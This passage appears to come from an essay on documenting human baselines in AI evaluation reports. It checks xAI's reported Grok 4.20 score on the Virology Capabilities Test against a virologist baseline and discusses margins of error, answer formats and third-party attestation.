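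A wrong format, a mislabelled statistic or a tiny sample can distort the expert score and therefore the formula's result, and a reader can't detect these problems from the result alone. A more elaborate formula doesn't fix this. Fernandez and colleagues scored agents by how many human standard deviations they were above or below the human mean, so an error in either the mean or the standard deviation also affects the agent's score. They warn that a change in how a test works can shift such a score even when behaviour stays the same.

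### Checking 0.54 against 0.22

In its April 2026 report on Grok 4.20, xAI gives the model's VCT score as 0.54 and the human baseline as 0.22. A reader can find about half of what they need to check that baseline in public documents.

| Check | Settled | Open |
|---|---|---|
| First source | The report cites SecureBio's paper for the test | The human column names no source |
| The number | SecureBio's 22.1% rounds to 0.22 | – |
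| Questions | The virologists each answered a matched selection from 322 | How many Grok answered, and whether they included images |
| Format and scoring | The virologists had to mark every correct statement | Which format Grok had |
| Tools | The virologists had the internet, but no AI or colleagues | Whether Grok could search or use other tools |
| Time and attempts | 15 to 30 minutes per question for the virologists | How many times Grok took the test, and how xAI combined the results |
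| Human statistic | Mean of 36 people | – |
| Uncertainty | – | The spread of the virologists' scores and the margin on Grok's |

The biggest gap is the answer format, which could be single-select or multiple-response. xAI calls VCT "multiple-choice" and labels the score "accuracy", but both terms fit either format. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state which variant they used when a test has several, and they note that "accuracy" may not tell readers what counted as correct. Other models' scores don't identify the format either, since 0.54 lies between o3's 59% on single-select and its 44% on multiple-response.

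xAI writes that both the single-agent and multi-agent versions of Grok 4.20 had access to its internal tools during evaluations, but it also doesn't specify whether the model used any on VCT. According to the report, the 0.54 comes from the single-agent version before xAI added safeguards, so its filters didn't lower the score.

To calculate the margin of error, the reader also needs the standard error of the model's score. For a score of m on q questions, this is roughly the square root of m(1 − m)/q, so a score of 0.54 on 322 questions has a standard error of 0.028. The virologists' standard error, with the assumed s of 0.11, is 0.018. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.033, which gives the lead of 0.32 a 95% margin of about 0.07. With the largest possible s, the margin would be about 0.15, still less than half the lead.

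Uncertainty about the test matters more, as three possible cases show.

| What Grok 4.20 may have taken | Expert score to compare | Lead | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 322 questions, multiple-response | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Only the 101 text questions, multiple-response | 0.30 (assumed) | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 322 single-select questions | 0.40, from OpenAI's o3 report | 0.14 | 0.05 for the model; unknown for the people |

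The model leads in every row, but its lead in the first row is more than twice its lead in the last. The evidence supports this restatement: "Grok 4.20 scored 54% on VCT, in a format that xAI did not specify. Thirty-six virologists, each working alone without AI, averaged 22% on the multiple-response version. The model probably outperformed the average virologist on this test, but the size of its lead is uncertain."

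If each question has six statements and mistakes are independent, as assumed earlier, the model's score of 54% corresponds to judging 90% of single statements correctly, against 78% for the virologists. That advantage is much smaller than the difference in scores, so even in the most favourable case the evidence doesn't support calling the model two and a half times as good as a virologist.

### Full documentation is feasible

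Reports that borrow human scores can document them more fully. *CogArena* takes most of its human data from earlier psychology studies, and an appendix gives the source of each task's baseline, how firmly that source supports it, and how the new task differs from the original. The appendix covers ten tasks in one table and a few paragraphs.

Fernandez and colleagues use 31 human reference scores for accuracy. They calculated 24 from data that the original researchers had released, and derived three from statistics in a published paper because the individual data weren't public. They set the other four themselves and label them as such. The table often also gives the exact group of participants. For a task about spotting fraudulent emails, for example, they used only the 99 of 296 participants whose conditions matched their version of the task.

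The visual-memory task in *CogArena* uses a different format from the 2008 experiment by Brady and colleagues that supplies its human baseline. In that experiment, people saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before, whereas the agent sees one picture and decides whether it is old or new. *CogArena* converts the human scores with a standard model of memory, which assumes that people have no general leaning towards "old" or "new". Under that model, 87.6% correct with two pictures corresponds to recognising about 79% of old pictures when they appear one at a time. *CogArena* adds that its computer-drawn pictures are probably easier to tell apart than the original photographs, so the human score may be too low and the agents may look better than they are.

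No one has yet tested people on *CogArena*'s own versions of the tasks, so Fernandez and colleagues make no claim about how agents compare with people on them. Collecting that data is their first priority for the next release. A company that borrowed VCT's baseline could write an entry in the same style: "Source: SecureBio, 36 virologists. Support: published average, individual scores not available. Difference: the model answered only the text questions."

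Pham and colleagues checked the human data before using it. Domingos and Han had published results from people who played the race game, with a statistical model of what made them choose the unsafe action. Pham and colleagues refitted the model to the public data, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Their four main estimates differed from the published ones by at most 0.002. A check like this can catch a misread column or a wrongly excluded participant, but it can't show that the people and the AI models faced comparable conditions.

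The same paper has a table that lists, for many of the studies it cites, what each study supports and the nearest claim it doesn't support. For VCT, the first column might read "average of 36 virologists on multiple-response questions" and the second "not a baseline for single-select scores". A line like this in each model report would have prevented several of the mismatches in the VCT comparisons.

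Psychologists often release anonymous data on each participant, which makes this kind of work easier. The makers of a virology test may have good reasons not to release such data. But the labels in *CogArena*'s table don't depend on open data, and three of the table's scores come from a study whose individual data aren't public.

### Tests the reader cannot see

The procedure can fail at the first step when a company wrote the test itself. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 report gives a score of 47.8% on Biosecurity VCT, which it describes as an internal companion to VCT. The report gives both tests the same reference number, so a reader who follows it would look for the human score in work on a different test. The virologists' 22% on VCT is not a baseline for Biosecurity VCT, which combines questions the model should refuse with questions it should answer. SpaceXAI doesn't report a human score for Biosecurity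 VCT.

Even with a well-documented test such as VCT, outsiders without access to the private questions can't judge whether the answer key is right, count the statements in each question or look for copies of the questions in a model's training data. ISED nevertheless advises evaluators to withhold sensitive details that could enable misuse or undermine an evaluation's validity.

A single example would still help. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one question preserves many of the benefits of keeping a test private. McCaslin and colleagues accept an example with the dangerous parts blacked out, if it still shows how complex the task is. For Grok 4.20, a question with all the virology removed would settle the largest open point in the check, as long as it kept the instruction to mark either one answer or every correct statement.

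An outside organisation could confirm much of the rest. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that third-party auditors take over the measurements from AI companies, partly because scores cited side by side are rarely comparable. This would make models easier to compare with one another, but to compare them with people, the auditor would also have to match its test to the one the people took.

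A short attestation of specific checks could be more useful to readers than a general assurance. SpaceXAI wrote that third-party evaluators had corroborated its internal results on Grok 4.6's cyber capabilities, but didn't name them or say which results they had checked. For a VCT comparison, a named organisation could confirm that the model's test matched the virologists' and state how many attempts the model got. If it had access to the individual scores, it could also publish their standard deviation.

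The organisation could also test the answer key by asking virologists who did not help write VCT to review a random sample. If they checked 50 answers and found no errors, the key's error rate would very likely be below 6%. If they disputed ten of the 50, errors in the key would probably explain part of the baseline virologists' low average, and the model's score would also need to be read with caution.
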